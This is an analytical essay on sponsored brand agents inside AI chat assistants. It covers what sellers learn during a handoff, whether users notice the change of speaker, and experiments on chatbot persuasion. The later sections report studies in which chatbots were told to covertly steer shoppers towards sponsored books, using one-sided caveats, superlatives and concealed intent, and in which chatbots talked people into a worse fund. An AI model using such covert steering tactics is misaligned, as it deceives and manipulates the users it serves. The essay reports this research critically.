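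It is also unclear whether any assistant with real users hands them over in this way. Dappier's tool for setting up brand agents is built on AdCP, according to Dappier's *Sales Agent MCP*, but a company can sell campaigns through AdCP without using the Sponsored Intelligence calls for the chats. Digiday listed LG Ads, Raptive and The Weather Company among AdCP's early supporters, though they joined before the standard covered brand agents. AdCP's guide names ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity as assistants that could hand users over, but this does not show that any of them does. OpenAI has described Sponsored Agents without mentioning AdCP. AdCP and the data tools that Kaziukėnas saw in Ads Manager both use MCP, but MCP is too widely used for this to show a link between them.

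### What the mattress company knows, turn by turn

The table shows how both designs handle the mattress shopper. The AdCP entries apply if the host describes the shopper's needs and budget in full, which the protocol seems to allow but does not require. Entries marked "inferred" are based on how the tools appear to work, and no company has confirmed them.

| Point in the conversation | What the seller knows with a Sponsored Agent | What the seller could know under AdCP |
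|---|---|---|
| The shopper tells the assistant about their back, partner and budget | Nothing | Nothing |
| The mattress card appears | Nothing about this shopper; the view is added to a total | Their needs and budget, if the host sent them when checking the offer |
| The shopper clicks | Someone clicked this ad, and may have a bad back (inferred from targeting) | Needs, budget, campaign, placement and any identity details the shopper agreed to share |
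| The agent asks how they sleep, and they answer "on my side, but my back is sore" | Sleeping position and sore back | Nothing new; the agent may not have needed to ask |
| The agent suggests the $1,100 model, and they reply "I said $900" | Budget | Nothing new |
| They ask when it could reach their postcode | Postcode | Postcode |
| They fill in a lead form, if there is one | Email address, linked to the chat (inferred) | Email address, if the host had not already shared it |
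| They go to the checkout | IP address and other details that any website receives (inferred), then name, delivery address and order | Name, delivery address and order (inferred) |

In the Sponsored Agent version, the company never learns that the shopper's partner overheats, because the shopper doesn't mention it again. It learns the budget only after the agent has recommended something too expensive. Under AdCP, the agent could receive the budget before sending its first message. It could use that to avoid wasting the shopper's time on a $1,100 mattress or, less scrupulously, to show them one at $899 even if the $700 model suited them just as well.

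The checkout row also shows that OpenAI's promise not to send the shopper's IP address to the advertiser covers little, because any website receives an IP address when someone visits it. OpenAI lets advertisers add tags to the links in ordinary ads to recognise visitors from ChatGPT. If the links in a Sponsored Agent's chat work the same way, the advertiser could tell which ad a buyer came from.

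### How separate the two conversations are

In the statement Schwartz quoted, OpenAI describes the sponsored chat as separate from the conversation the user started. If OpenAI follows its rules, the two transcripts do stay separate. The seller can still use the ad that brought the user to guess what they told the assistant, or learn it if the user repeats it in the sponsored chat.

An advertiser can guess what a user was discussing from the *context hints* it wrote to describe the conversations in which its ad would be relevant. Suppose a mattress company writes one ad for people with back pain and another for people who sleep hot, and links each ad to a different agent. Everyone who reaches the back-pain agent has clicked the back-pain ad, so the company can tell that agent to begin with spinal support, even though OpenAI has not passed on any of the original conversation.

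How reliable the guess is depends on who sees the ad and who clicks it:

odds after a click = starting odds × how much likelier they are to see the ad × how much likelier they are to click it

Suppose that 10% of people discussing mattresses have a bad back, which makes the starting odds 1 to 9. If the ad is six times as likely to appear in their conversations as in other people's, the odds for someone who sees it are 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. If people with bad backs are also three times as likely as others to click when they see it, the odds for someone who clicks are 18 to 9, or about a 67% chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a company could make a fairly good guess about someone it knew almost nothing about, without receiving any personal data.

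The real figures could be much lower. OpenAI tells advertisers that hints don't work as exact keywords and don't guarantee that an ad will appear in particular conversations. Matching also seems to have still been loose in July, judging by Seer's scores for how well ads fitted the answers. A company can already make the same guess about people who click a search ad for back-pain mattresses, but a brand agent can check its guess by asking a question. OpenAI's ban on ads in sensitive conversations should prevent the most harmful guesses, such as those about grief or debt, as long as OpenAI recognises those conversations.

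Personalisation makes it harder for the company to guess reliably, and for the shopper to understand, why an ad appeared. The ad might appear because of a conversation about back exercises three weeks earlier, and the company isn't told this. The shopper can select "About this ad" to find out why, preferably before telling the agent anything.

The advertiser doesn't have to guess what users told the assistant if they repeat it to the advertiser's agent. A shopper who believes that the assistant is still listening might write "the soft ones were bad for me after the operation I told you about", and then explain the operation when the agent asks. Under the wording of OpenAI's help page, the shopper has sent those messages directly to the advertiser. A mattress company would then have part of the shopper's medical history, even though OpenAI had kept its promise. Other users will repeat such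 details knowingly, because they think a good recommendation is worth it. A log of the chats would not show which users knew they were writing to the advertiser.

A shopper who is asked again about their sore back could infer that a new agent has joined, because the original assistant already had that information. An AdCP host that passes on the shopper's intent removes this clue, because the brand agent can continue the conversation without asking again. But the host could also tell the seller only that the shopper wants a medium-firm mattress for side sleeping, and leave out the operation. A shopper typing freely to a Sponsored Agent might mention the operation in the first message.

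The separation also applies mainly to the seller. Both conversations happen in ChatGPT, so OpenAI's systems handle both. OpenAI says that clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory, but it can use a person's interactions with ads to choose later ones if personalisation is on. The help page doesn't specify whether messages to a brand agent count as interactions. If they do, what the shopper tells the mattress company about a divorce could influence which ads the shopper sees later.

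## Why users may not notice that the speaker has changed

A shopper who mentions "the operation I told you about" to the mattress company's agent has missed the handoff, despite having clicked a card marked "Sponsored" to get there. To avoid this, the shopper has to see a cue that the new chat is different, understand that somebody else is now speaking, keep that in mind while discussing foam and delivery dates, and treat the recommendations as a seller's. Each step depends on the one before, so the chance of completing all four is a product:

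P(all four) = P(see) × P(understand | see) × P(remember | understand) × P(adjust | remember)

The bar means "given that". If 90% of the shoppers who reached each step got through it, about 66% would get through all four. A platform that checked only whether people had seen the label would report 90%.

No published experiment appears to have tested these steps when an assistant hands a user to a brand agent. The closest evidence comes from studies of phone calls, voice assistants, news sites and chatbots that argue about politics. In most of those settings, people had not clicked a labelled ad first.

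Much of this research draws on the *persuasion knowledge model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994). According to the model, people learn from experience how others try to influence them, but can only use this knowledge once they recognise that someone is trying. They can then respond in whatever way serves their own goals, although the model is often summarised as saying that they resist. The mattress shopper, for example, might happily keep listening and ask for the cheapest mattress. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018) point out in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition* that recognition also depends on having met something similar before. Most adults have dealt with a salesperson in a shop, but few have dealt with a seller's chatbot that opened inside their chat assistant.

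### Seeing that something has changed

People can miss a change of speaker even when they hear it happen. Kimberly Fenn and colleagues interviewed people by phone, and after the third of twelve questions a different woman took over without announcement. Jarrett (2011), in *Change deafness*, reports that only 1 of 16 people noticed in the first experiment and 1 of 24 in the second, even when a "supervisor" asked them directly afterwards. When a man took over from a woman, 11 of 12 noticed.

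Fenn's team also warned people that the voice might change, and 9 of 12 then noticed. They could hear the difference, but without a warning they had no reason to listen for it. The researchers suggest that we normally assume the person we are talking to will stay the same, which lets us concentrate on what they are saying. A shopper busy comparing mattresses may well make the same assumption.

Clicking a sponsored card is more like being warned of the change than like having the speaker swapped silently, so the warned group's result is probably the better guide to Sponsored Agents. It is still a rough guide, because the group had only twelve people. A quarter of them missed the change even though they were expecting it.

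Users of a text chat have no voice to recognise, so they have to rely on the screen and on what the agent writes. *Top-down effect of dialogue coherence on perceived speaker identity* (Warnke and de Ruiter, 2023) found that what people say affects who we think is speaking. Sixty people listened to pairs of short remarks, with both remarks in each pair spoken by the same person. After "We just moved into a new house", the follow-up "Come by" makes sense from the same speaker, while "Where?" sounds like someone else's reply. Listeners thought they heard one speaker in 82% of the pairs that made sense from one speaker, but in only 61% of those that made more sense as an exchange between two. The difference disappeared when the researchers scrambled the word order.

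Unlike ordinary chat users, these listeners knew that their task was to judge who was speaking. But the result supports the idea that being asked again about a sore back can alert the shopper to the handoff. Without that repeated question, the shopper depends more on the label to learn that the speaker has changed.

People often don't look at labels. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans of the University of Georgia tracked people's eye movements as they read sponsored articles. According to Netimperative, 40% of readers looked at a label at the top of the page, 60% at one at the bottom, and 90% at one in an outlined box in the middle of the story. More people may have seen the label in the middle because they were already reading there. In a chat, people read the newest message, and a label at the top of the conversation would scroll out of sight after a few replies unless the platform kept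 it on screen.

### Understanding that it is another party

In early 2017, Amazeen and Wojdynski tested how well people understand labels on native advertising. They showed 800 American adults a web page with an article about mobile banking that a bank had paid for. For most participants, the page carried a label connecting the article to Bank of America or describing it as partner or sponsored content. Only 9% of those participants recognised the article as advertising.

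The wording affected recognition, which was 3.4% with "partner content", 9.8% with "sponsored content" and 12.0% with "paid advertisement from" the sponsor. Large text on a red background raised recognition from 5.5% to 11.0%. Adding the bank's logo raised it from 6.6% to 10.5%, but that difference was only marginally significant. Wojdynski and Evans had found that wording had a bigger effect in their own study. Netimperative reports that readers in that study were seven times more likely to identify an article as paid for when its label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" instead of "brand voice" or "presented by".

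The 9% may be somewhat too low. The researchers first asked whether the page contained any advertising, and 48% of participants said yes. They then asked where it was, and counted only answers that referred to the article or the whole page. They acknowledge that some people may have realised the bank had paid for the article but thought the question was about banners.

I expect most shoppers to know that a Sponsored Agent's card is an ad, a much higher share than the 9% of readers who recognised the article as one. Those readers had come to the page for an article and could learn who had paid for it only from a label, whereas the mattress shopper has chosen to click a company's card. Shoppers may be less sure that the company also controls everything the chatbot writes, and the native advertising studies did not test anything like that.

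The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined whether clearer labels help people recognize ads in its 2017 staff report "Blurred Lines". According to Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are*, researchers interviewed 48 people and tracked their eye movements across eight sets of web pages, four with search results and four with native ads. One group saw the original ads, and the other saw the same ads with labels that were easier to see or understand. Most of the clearer labels raised recognition by 10% to 45%, according to Klein Moynihan Turco's *FTC Issues Report on Advertising Law Study*, but many participants still missed some of the ads.

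The FTC concluded that commonsense changes to wording, position, size and colour can greatly improve recognition of advertising. The study had so few participants that the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. If the two groups were equal, one person responding differently would change a group's result by about four percentage points. The researchers also judged recognition mostly from people's comments and eye movements, as Loeb & Loeb (2018) explain. This avoided prompting participants to think about advertising, but it left more to interpretation. The study gives platforms good reason to test clearer labels in chats, though it doesn't show which labels will work there.

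Voice assistants are a closer parallel to the handoff, because another company's software can answer through the same device. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 237 people about Amazon's assistant, which runs both Amazon's functions and "skills" made by other developers. At the start, 62.4% believed that Amazon had programmed everything Alexa says. The researchers then explained third-party skills, showed participants videos of someone using Alexa, and asked whether each function was Amazon's or a third party's.

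When Alexa launched the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 79.7% of participants correctly identified it as a third-party skill. Only 33.3% did so for a skill that gave baseball scores, and 3.0% for one that offered to turn on parental controls, which the researchers had built to sound like part of Alexa. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so something participants saw or heard apparently made them think of Amazon. Their explanations of a similar set of audio messages suggest why. Many thought a message was genuine because it was about something Alexa might plausibly do, or because it sounded like Alexa.

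*Jeopardy!* may have been easier to recognise as not made by Amazon because its host's voice replaced Alexa's. It is also a famous programme that few people would expect Amazon to have made, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the name.

Experience with Alexa did not reliably help users tell Amazon's own functions from third-party skills. Among the 41 owners who had used it several times a day for at least a year, only 22.0% recognised the baseball skill as a third party's. In another video, a user gave their name to a third-party bedtime story skill, and 56.1% of these frequent users thought only Amazon had learned the name, compared with 41.4% of all participants. But frequent users did better when someone added a ball to an Amazon shopping cart, where the correct answer was "only Amazon". Perhaps heavy use had led them to attribute everything to Amazon, which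 would explain both results.

The Alexa figures probably overstate the problem for Sponsored Agents, since the skills had no visible label and nobody had clicked an ad to open them. The way people reasoned is more worrying, because a shopper who identifies the speaker by what it is doing will conclude that a chatbot recommending a mattress is still ChatGPT, which makes the same kind of recommendation.

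A familiar logo can help users notice that another company is involved. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to look for a hotel with ChatGPT, which used an Expedia plugin, and with Google's Gemini, which used Google Hotels, and then to draw where their data went. With ChatGPT, all 21 understood that Expedia was involved, and participants mentioned noticing its icon. Most did not notice the Google Hotels icon in Gemini, and many regarded Google Hotels as just another part of Google. A little-known mattress company's logo might not help as much as Expedia's. Drawing the data flow may also have made participants think harder about who was involved than they would while shopping.

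The drawings suggest another possible misunderstanding. All the participants thought ChatGPT passed their information to Expedia. Someone who pictures a Sponsored Agent the same way would correctly see the mattress company as a separate party, but wrongly assume it already had everything they told ChatGPT. They might then see no harm in telling it about the operation again.

### Remembering it while chatting

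People who see and understand a label can still forget it. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, participants read the article, did a short distracting task, and later had to pick its publisher from five news organisations. Only 27% of those who had read it on a Vox page chose Vox, not much better than the 20% expected from guessing. Among those who had read it on a *New York Times* or *Wall Street Journal* page, 40% chose correctly. These readers had less reason to care who published the article than a shopper has to care who is selling a mattress, but the result suggests that people easily forget where they read something.

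A label that stays on screen may solve much of the problem. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. One group saw an "AI-generated" card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, and 97.8% of them recalled the label afterwards. However, 29.5% of the people who saw no label also remembered seeing one, so some people in the labelled group may have assumed there was a label without noticing it.

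The conversations in the experiment lasted only two to six turns, while a mattress shopper might ask twenty questions, stop to measure the bed, and come back the next day. Answering a survey question correctly is also easier than remembering that the seller's chatbot is speaking while reading its explanation of why the cheaper model won't suit a sore back. The experiment shows that people can remember a persistent label through a short chat, but it did not test longer or more distracting chats.

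### Trusting the new speaker differently

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also measured whether knowing about the chatbot made people harder to persuade. The conversation moved people's support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with the AI label. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's purpose and instructions, and their support moved by only 6.3 points. This group was also more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict.

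The AI label may have failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group said they had been talking to an AI, and a shopper coming from ChatGPT would also know they were talking to one.

The third group's disclosure was much franker than anything an advertiser is likely to write. It included the chatbot's instruction to hide its aim, so the experiment doesn't show how much a plain statement of purpose would have helped. Such a statement might have less effect on someone who has just clicked a mattress ad and already expects a sales pitch. It would matter most to shoppers who had lost track of who was speaking.

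Knowing that another company is involved can also make people more comfortable. Of the 21 people Wang and colleagues interviewed, 16 had no privacy concerns about using ChatGPT with Expedia, while all but one had concerns about Gemini. Some knew Expedia well and were used to booking through it. A shopper who likes a mattress brand might likewise trust its agent more after noticing the handoff, and that trust could be reasonable if the brand deserves it.

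Studies of several agents working together have mostly focused on making the switch convenient. *One Agent Too Many* (2024), for example, compared choosing an assistant yourself with letting the system choose, and used a questionnaire to measure how useful the 19 pilot participants found each approach. *Migratable AI* (Tejwani, Moreno and colleagues, 2020) did measure trust. Its 72 participants took part in a mock job interview, where they talked to an Alexa device at "home", a robot receptionist and a screen in the waiting room. The later agents either copied the first one's look and voice or had their own, and either had the information the person had given earlier agents or had to ask for it again.

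Both kinds of continuity raised trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.67 when the look and voice stayed the same and 0.61 when they changed. The averages with and without information carried over were almost identical to these. But the group that got both kinds of continuity trusted the agents significantly more than each of the other three groups. A Sponsored Agent that resembles ChatGPT but has to ask about the sore back again offers only one kind. Shoppers could trust it more if the assistant also passed on their needs.

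Some participants became suspicious when an agent that looked different knew what they had told the previous one. One participant said that after the receptionist "knew what I told Alexa, I no longer trusted Alexa". Users could therefore lose trust in a platform's own assistant if the platform shares their needs with a clearly separate seller. However, none of these agents was selling anything, and the participants were mostly young adults walking between physical machines, so the study is better evidence about what creates a feeling of continuity than about how shoppers would behave.

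Platforms may also have a commercial reason to keep the change subtle. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's study, readers who recognised the native ad rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 out of 7, compared with 4.46 among those who did not. Recognition may not have caused the whole difference, because people who spotted the ad also tended to be younger and more educated. Still, a platform could reasonably fear losing some goodwill if its label makes users notice the change.

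*Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem* (Pachal, 2026) cites a survey in which 24% of American shoppers who use AI said one reason was to avoid ads and sponsored results. Pachal compares asking an assistant for a recommendation to hiring a researcher, who weighs the sources for you. Once the shopper is talking to a brand agent, nobody is weighing the sources for them, so a shopper who is used to leaving that to the assistant needs to start doing it again.

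### An experiment on the handoff itself

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes fairly close to the missing experiment on whether users notice a change of speaker. Its participants shopped with a chatbot that, in some conditions, nudged them towards sponsored products, either openly or while concealing its intent. But the same chatbot both advised participants and promoted the products, so the speaker never changed.

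To test the handoff, researchers could give people a budget and a description of the sleeper they are buying for, and let them ask an assistant for advice. A sponsored card would appear below one of the answers. People would decide for themselves whether to click, since those who click may be less wary of advertising than those who don't. The researchers would then randomly assign everyone who clicked to one of four versions:

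- a chat that looks like the assistant's, with "Sponsored" at the top
- the same chat with "This chatbot works for the mattress company" fixed on the screen
- a chat with the company's own name, colours and logo
- the company's website, with the same agent in a chat window

The agent would use the same model and instructions in every version. After either two or ten messages, the researchers would ask who was recommending the mattress and who decided what the chatbot could say. They should ask each person only once, because the question reminds people that the speaker has changed. They could also count how many people referred to something they had told only the assistant, and how many went back to the assistant for a second opinion. Paying participants more for choosing a mattress that suits the sleeper and the budget would give them a reason to care about the advice.

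The researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 70% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would have to recruit many more, because not everyone would click. It would also be worth bringing the same people back over several weeks. Wojdynski wondered, in the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, how recognition would change as native ads became less novel. Regular users of Sponsored Agents might learn to spot them, or they might become like the frequent Alexa users who took the baseball skill for Amazon's.

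The results would show which step was failing. If people answered correctly after two messages but not after ten, they would be forgetting, and a fixed label might help them. If a clearer label led more people to answer correctly but they still bought the $1,100 mattress just as often, they would know who was speaking and trust the recommendation anyway.

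## How far a selling chatbot sways choices, and whether labels help

People can know that a chatbot is promoting something and still choose what it promotes. Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University told chatbots to sell particular books, and more than half of the users picked one of those books even when it was labelled as sponsored. Their paper, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, is the most detailed evidence so far on how strongly a selling chatbot sways shoppers. However, it tested a shopping assistant that favoured some products over others, whereas a brand agent, such as a mattress company's, sells only its own company's products.

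### Five ways to sell a book

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated Kindle titles and expected to receive it afterwards. Participants were not told that the software had randomly chosen a fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore as good a match as the others on average, and someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

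The first experiment, in January 2026, randomly divided 1,209 people between three versions of the shop:

- **Search with placement:** a normal search page showed ten books at a time, with the two sponsored ones at the top and no label.
- **Chat with placement:** a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally.
- **Chat with persuasion:** the screen looked the same, but the chatbot had instructions to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products" and never to reveal this.

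The second experiment, in February, divided another 803 people between two more:

- **Persuasion with a label:** people read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Hidden persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each chat ran on one of five models, picked at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the recommendations had seemed biased and, if so, towards which books. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The detection score in the table is the average of these scores.

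| Version | Chose a sponsored book (95% interval) | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) | 14.6% | 9.5% |

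Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the rise of 4.4 percentage points could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points (interval 25.4 to 43.3), and the five models did not differ reliably.

One way to express this is as the share of people the persuasion moved, out of those who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book:

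share moved = (rate with persuasion − rate with placement) / (100% − rate with placement)

This gives 34.4 / 73.2, or about 47%. The same calculation gives 39% for the labelled version and 19% for the hidden one. It assumes that the sales talk put nobody off a sponsored book they would otherwise have chosen.

People showed no clear sign of regretting these choices. After choosing, they could swap the book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbots had created real conviction. But about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue where the average price was $7.40. Many of them cannot have cared much which book they got, which would have made them easier to sway.

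The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the unlabelled persuasion version, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, compared with 10 of 133 in the search version.

### What the label changed

The rate was 5.7 points lower with the label than without it, but the interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The label may have done nothing, or it may have prevented a fair amount of steering. The comparison is also weakened because the two groups took part in separate experiments about three weeks apart, without random assignment to see a label or not. Still, halving the effect of persuasion would have required a drop of about 17 points, which is outside the interval.

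The label helped people detect the promotion, though the score of 35.1% seems low for a group that had read a warning and could see the labels. The wording of the question may partly explain the low score, since someone who saw "Sponsored" on a book but thought the chatbot had described it fairly could reasonably answer that the chatbot was not biased.

When the chatbot hid its intent, the detection score fell below 10%. Only 14.6% of people noticed any bias, which is not reliably more than in the two versions where the software only put sponsored books first. But the share of people choosing a sponsored book was also 20.5 percentage points lower than with open persuasion. A brand agent has no need to hide its intent because it is already labeled as a seller, so it can push as hard as the company likes.

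### How the chatbots persuaded

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' tactics into eleven types and used three language models to find them in the transcripts. They counted a tactic only when all three models agreed, then compared how often each tactic appeared in descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books.

In the unlabelled persuasion version, superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. The chatbots also more often linked sponsored books to the user's tastes (by 65 points), praised them in ways the catalogue could not confirm (43 points) and cited their popularity (33 points). Outright false claims were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

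The chatbots described unsponsored books less favorably. Caveats and warnings appeared 55 percentage points more often for unsponsored books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read the book appeared 42 points more often. These two tactics were also the most strongly linked to readers choosing a sponsored book. After allowing for the other tactics, conversations in which only the unsponsored books got caveats were about 21 points more likely to end with a sponsored choice than those that treated both kinds alike. This link may not be causal, because the chatbots chose their tactics during the conversation, and an undecided reader may both prompt more caveats and be easier to persuade.

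Such tactics are hard to spot because each description can be accurate, even if a chatbot writes a paragraph about one mattress and a line about another. The chatbots were no more even-handed in the labelled version, where they used nearly identical tactics but sometimes also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### Noticing is not much protection

Two 2024 experiments with older models had similar results. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 179 people with chatbots that worked personalised product ads into their answers. Participants did everyday online tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one with hidden ads or one with labelled ads, and did not know that the study was about advertising (AIhub, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, 2026). They struggled to detect the ads, and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they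 learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. High ratings for a chatbot's answers are therefore weak evidence that users would accept how it produced them.

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people make a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers varied which product the assistant quietly favoured. They estimated that about 36% of people would have switched if the assistant had favoured the other product. In this study, 61% noticed the steering, perhaps because a chatbot's favourite is easier to spot when there are only two options. The steering worked better on people who missed it, but it also clearly affected those who noticed.

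In both the book and the two-product experiments, the promoted option could have been a good choice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could talk people into a plainly worse one. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, meaning it was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This would be true, for example, if two funds held the same shares but one charged less.

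The share of people choosing the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

The researchers also told some participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice. The chatbot had just as much influence. This is the closest published evidence to a brand agent, because the participants knew which company was behind the chatbot and that it stood to gain. A mattress shopper who understands that the company controls the agent might still take its advice.

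### When telling people does change what they do

Disclosure sharply reduced chatbots' sales in a 2019 field experiment. For *Machines vs. Humans*, Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When they disclosed it before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

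Luo and colleagues studied phone calls in which customers were surprised to learn that the voice was an AI. Customers who were told saw the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. The negative effect of disclosure was smaller among people with more experience of AI. Users who arrive from ChatGPT have that experience and expect a machine, so the same disclosure at a handoff should lose the seller almost no sales.

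This fits the political experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, where an AI label made no measurable difference but revealing the chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its influence. They could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction on a 100-point scale. The fuller disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence by an estimated 4.4 to 9.3 points, and the estimates showed a reduction on all 60 policy issues.

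Disclosure worked in the political experiment but did little for the bank's chatbot and the sponsored books. One reason may be that the political disclosure gave more detail. People in that experiment read the actual instructions, whereas the book buyers learned only that the chatbot would promote some products. The type of decision may also matter. Someone can respond to a political argument by keeping the opinion they already had, but a person choosing between five unfamiliar books has no earlier choice to fall back on. The mattress shopper can fall back on the assistant's advice and a $900 budget.

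Full disclosure also made people think less of the sender. They found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A mattress company that published its agent's instructions could lose both sales and goodwill, so few companies are likely to do it voluntarily.

### How disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire

Research on human advisers suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people who know about an adviser's conflict generally do not discount the advice enough. It also found that disclosure can lead advisers to exaggerate more, partly to offset the expected discount and partly because they feel that warning people makes it morally acceptable. The same researchers tested both motives in a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

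The person who gets the advice ends up with this error:

error = exaggeration − discount

In an invented example, a salesperson makes a mattress sound worth $200 more than it is, and a mildly sceptical shopper takes $50 off that estimate, so the shopper overvalues it by $150. If the salesperson discloses a commission, the shopper takes off $100 instead, but the salesperson now exaggerates by $300, and the error grows to $200. Disclosure reduces the error only if the amount the shopper takes off rises by more than the exaggeration does, which isn't guaranteed.

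In the book experiment, the label hardly changed the chatbots' tactics, and a chatbot probably does not feel morally free to exaggerate because it is labeled. But the researchers had fixed the chatbots' instructions, and a company can change its own. If a clearer label reduced the mattress company's sales, its marketing team could rewrite the instructions until sales recovered. The team might also feel entitled to do so because the chat is labeled "Sponsored". A platform that tests a label for a few weeks would miss this response if the companies take longer to adapt.

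Other experiments have found that disclosure works. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that it works best in laboratory studies that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. The political chatbot's disclosure came close to that, because it quoted an order to conceal. A label that says only "This chatbot works for the mattress company" gives a shopper a reason to be careful but no idea how much less to trust its advice. The paper also mentions arguments that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm in real life. The mattress company has to consider bad reviews and returns, at least if buyers can tell that they got poor advice.

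### Product chatbots can help buyers

Large trials in real shops suggest that many chatbots are useful even though they work for a seller. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on a large international shopping platform in the autumn of 2023, covering about 44,600 customers who had asked a question before buying one of the platform's own products. Two-thirds reached a chatbot, and the rest got a message that no help was available.

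The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%. The share of people who bought something rose by 21.7%, from about 6.0% to 7.3%, while the average amount each buyer spent did not change reliably. Buyers did not return more products, and there was weak evidence that they gave better ratings. Across the platform's uses of AI, less experienced customers benefited most, which is consistent with the technology helping people find and understand products.

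Customers who were refused help may have been annoyed, which could explain part of the increase. In further tests, the chatbot did about as well as human staff. Customers who had the chatbot with a human in reserve spent 11.5% more than those who had only humans, though the difference was borderline significant. Two of the researchers consulted for the platform and another worked there.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a newer trial on 100 websites, including some that sell beds and sofas. A sales chatbot raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (interval 5.1% to 14.9%), though only 8% of visitors typed anything to it. The chatbot introduced itself as an AI. Return rates were 4.0% with it and 4.1% without, and complaints did not rise. The researchers had barred it from inventing discounts or scarcity, and auditors found pressure tactics in 0.01% of its messages.

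Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the chatbot, many of the sites came through his own network, and he doesn't claim that the statistics were independently reviewed. Still, the result is in line with the earlier platform's. It also suggests that a model can learn to sell. Among visitors who chatted, the company's model, trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, produced 21.6% more conversions (purchases, bookings or leads) than GPT-5.2 with the same tools. The company's model more often asked what people needed before recommending anything.

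Returns and complaints only partly measure whether buyers did well. A shopper who pays $1,100 for a comfortable mattress will keep it, and may never learn that another company sold a similar one for $800. But these trials make it unlikely that product chatbots mostly sell people things they soon regret.

### What carries over to a handoff

The 55.5% from the labelled version of the book experiment is the best starting point for a Sponsored Agent, because in both cases the user is told about the selling. But it is probably much too high as an estimate of how often an agent could win a customer from a rival company. The book chatbot described all five options, and its most successful tactics made four of them sound dull or risky. The mattress company's agent cannot control how rivals appear in the assistant's answer or on their own websites. The researchers also asked participants not to look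 the books up elsewhere, but a person spending $1,100 may well check other sources.

The effect should persist better when the shopper is choosing within the company's own range, because the agent describes every option. It can praise the $1,100 model warmly and warn about the $900 model's back support, and the shopper may have no other source on how the two compare. Real agents could even sway shoppers more than the book chatbots did, because a company can choose the model that best fits what the shopper has said, while the book chatbots had to promote titles picked at random. The shopping platform's chatbot did not increase spending per buyer, which is more reassuring, but nothing in the study suggests that the platform had instructed it to.

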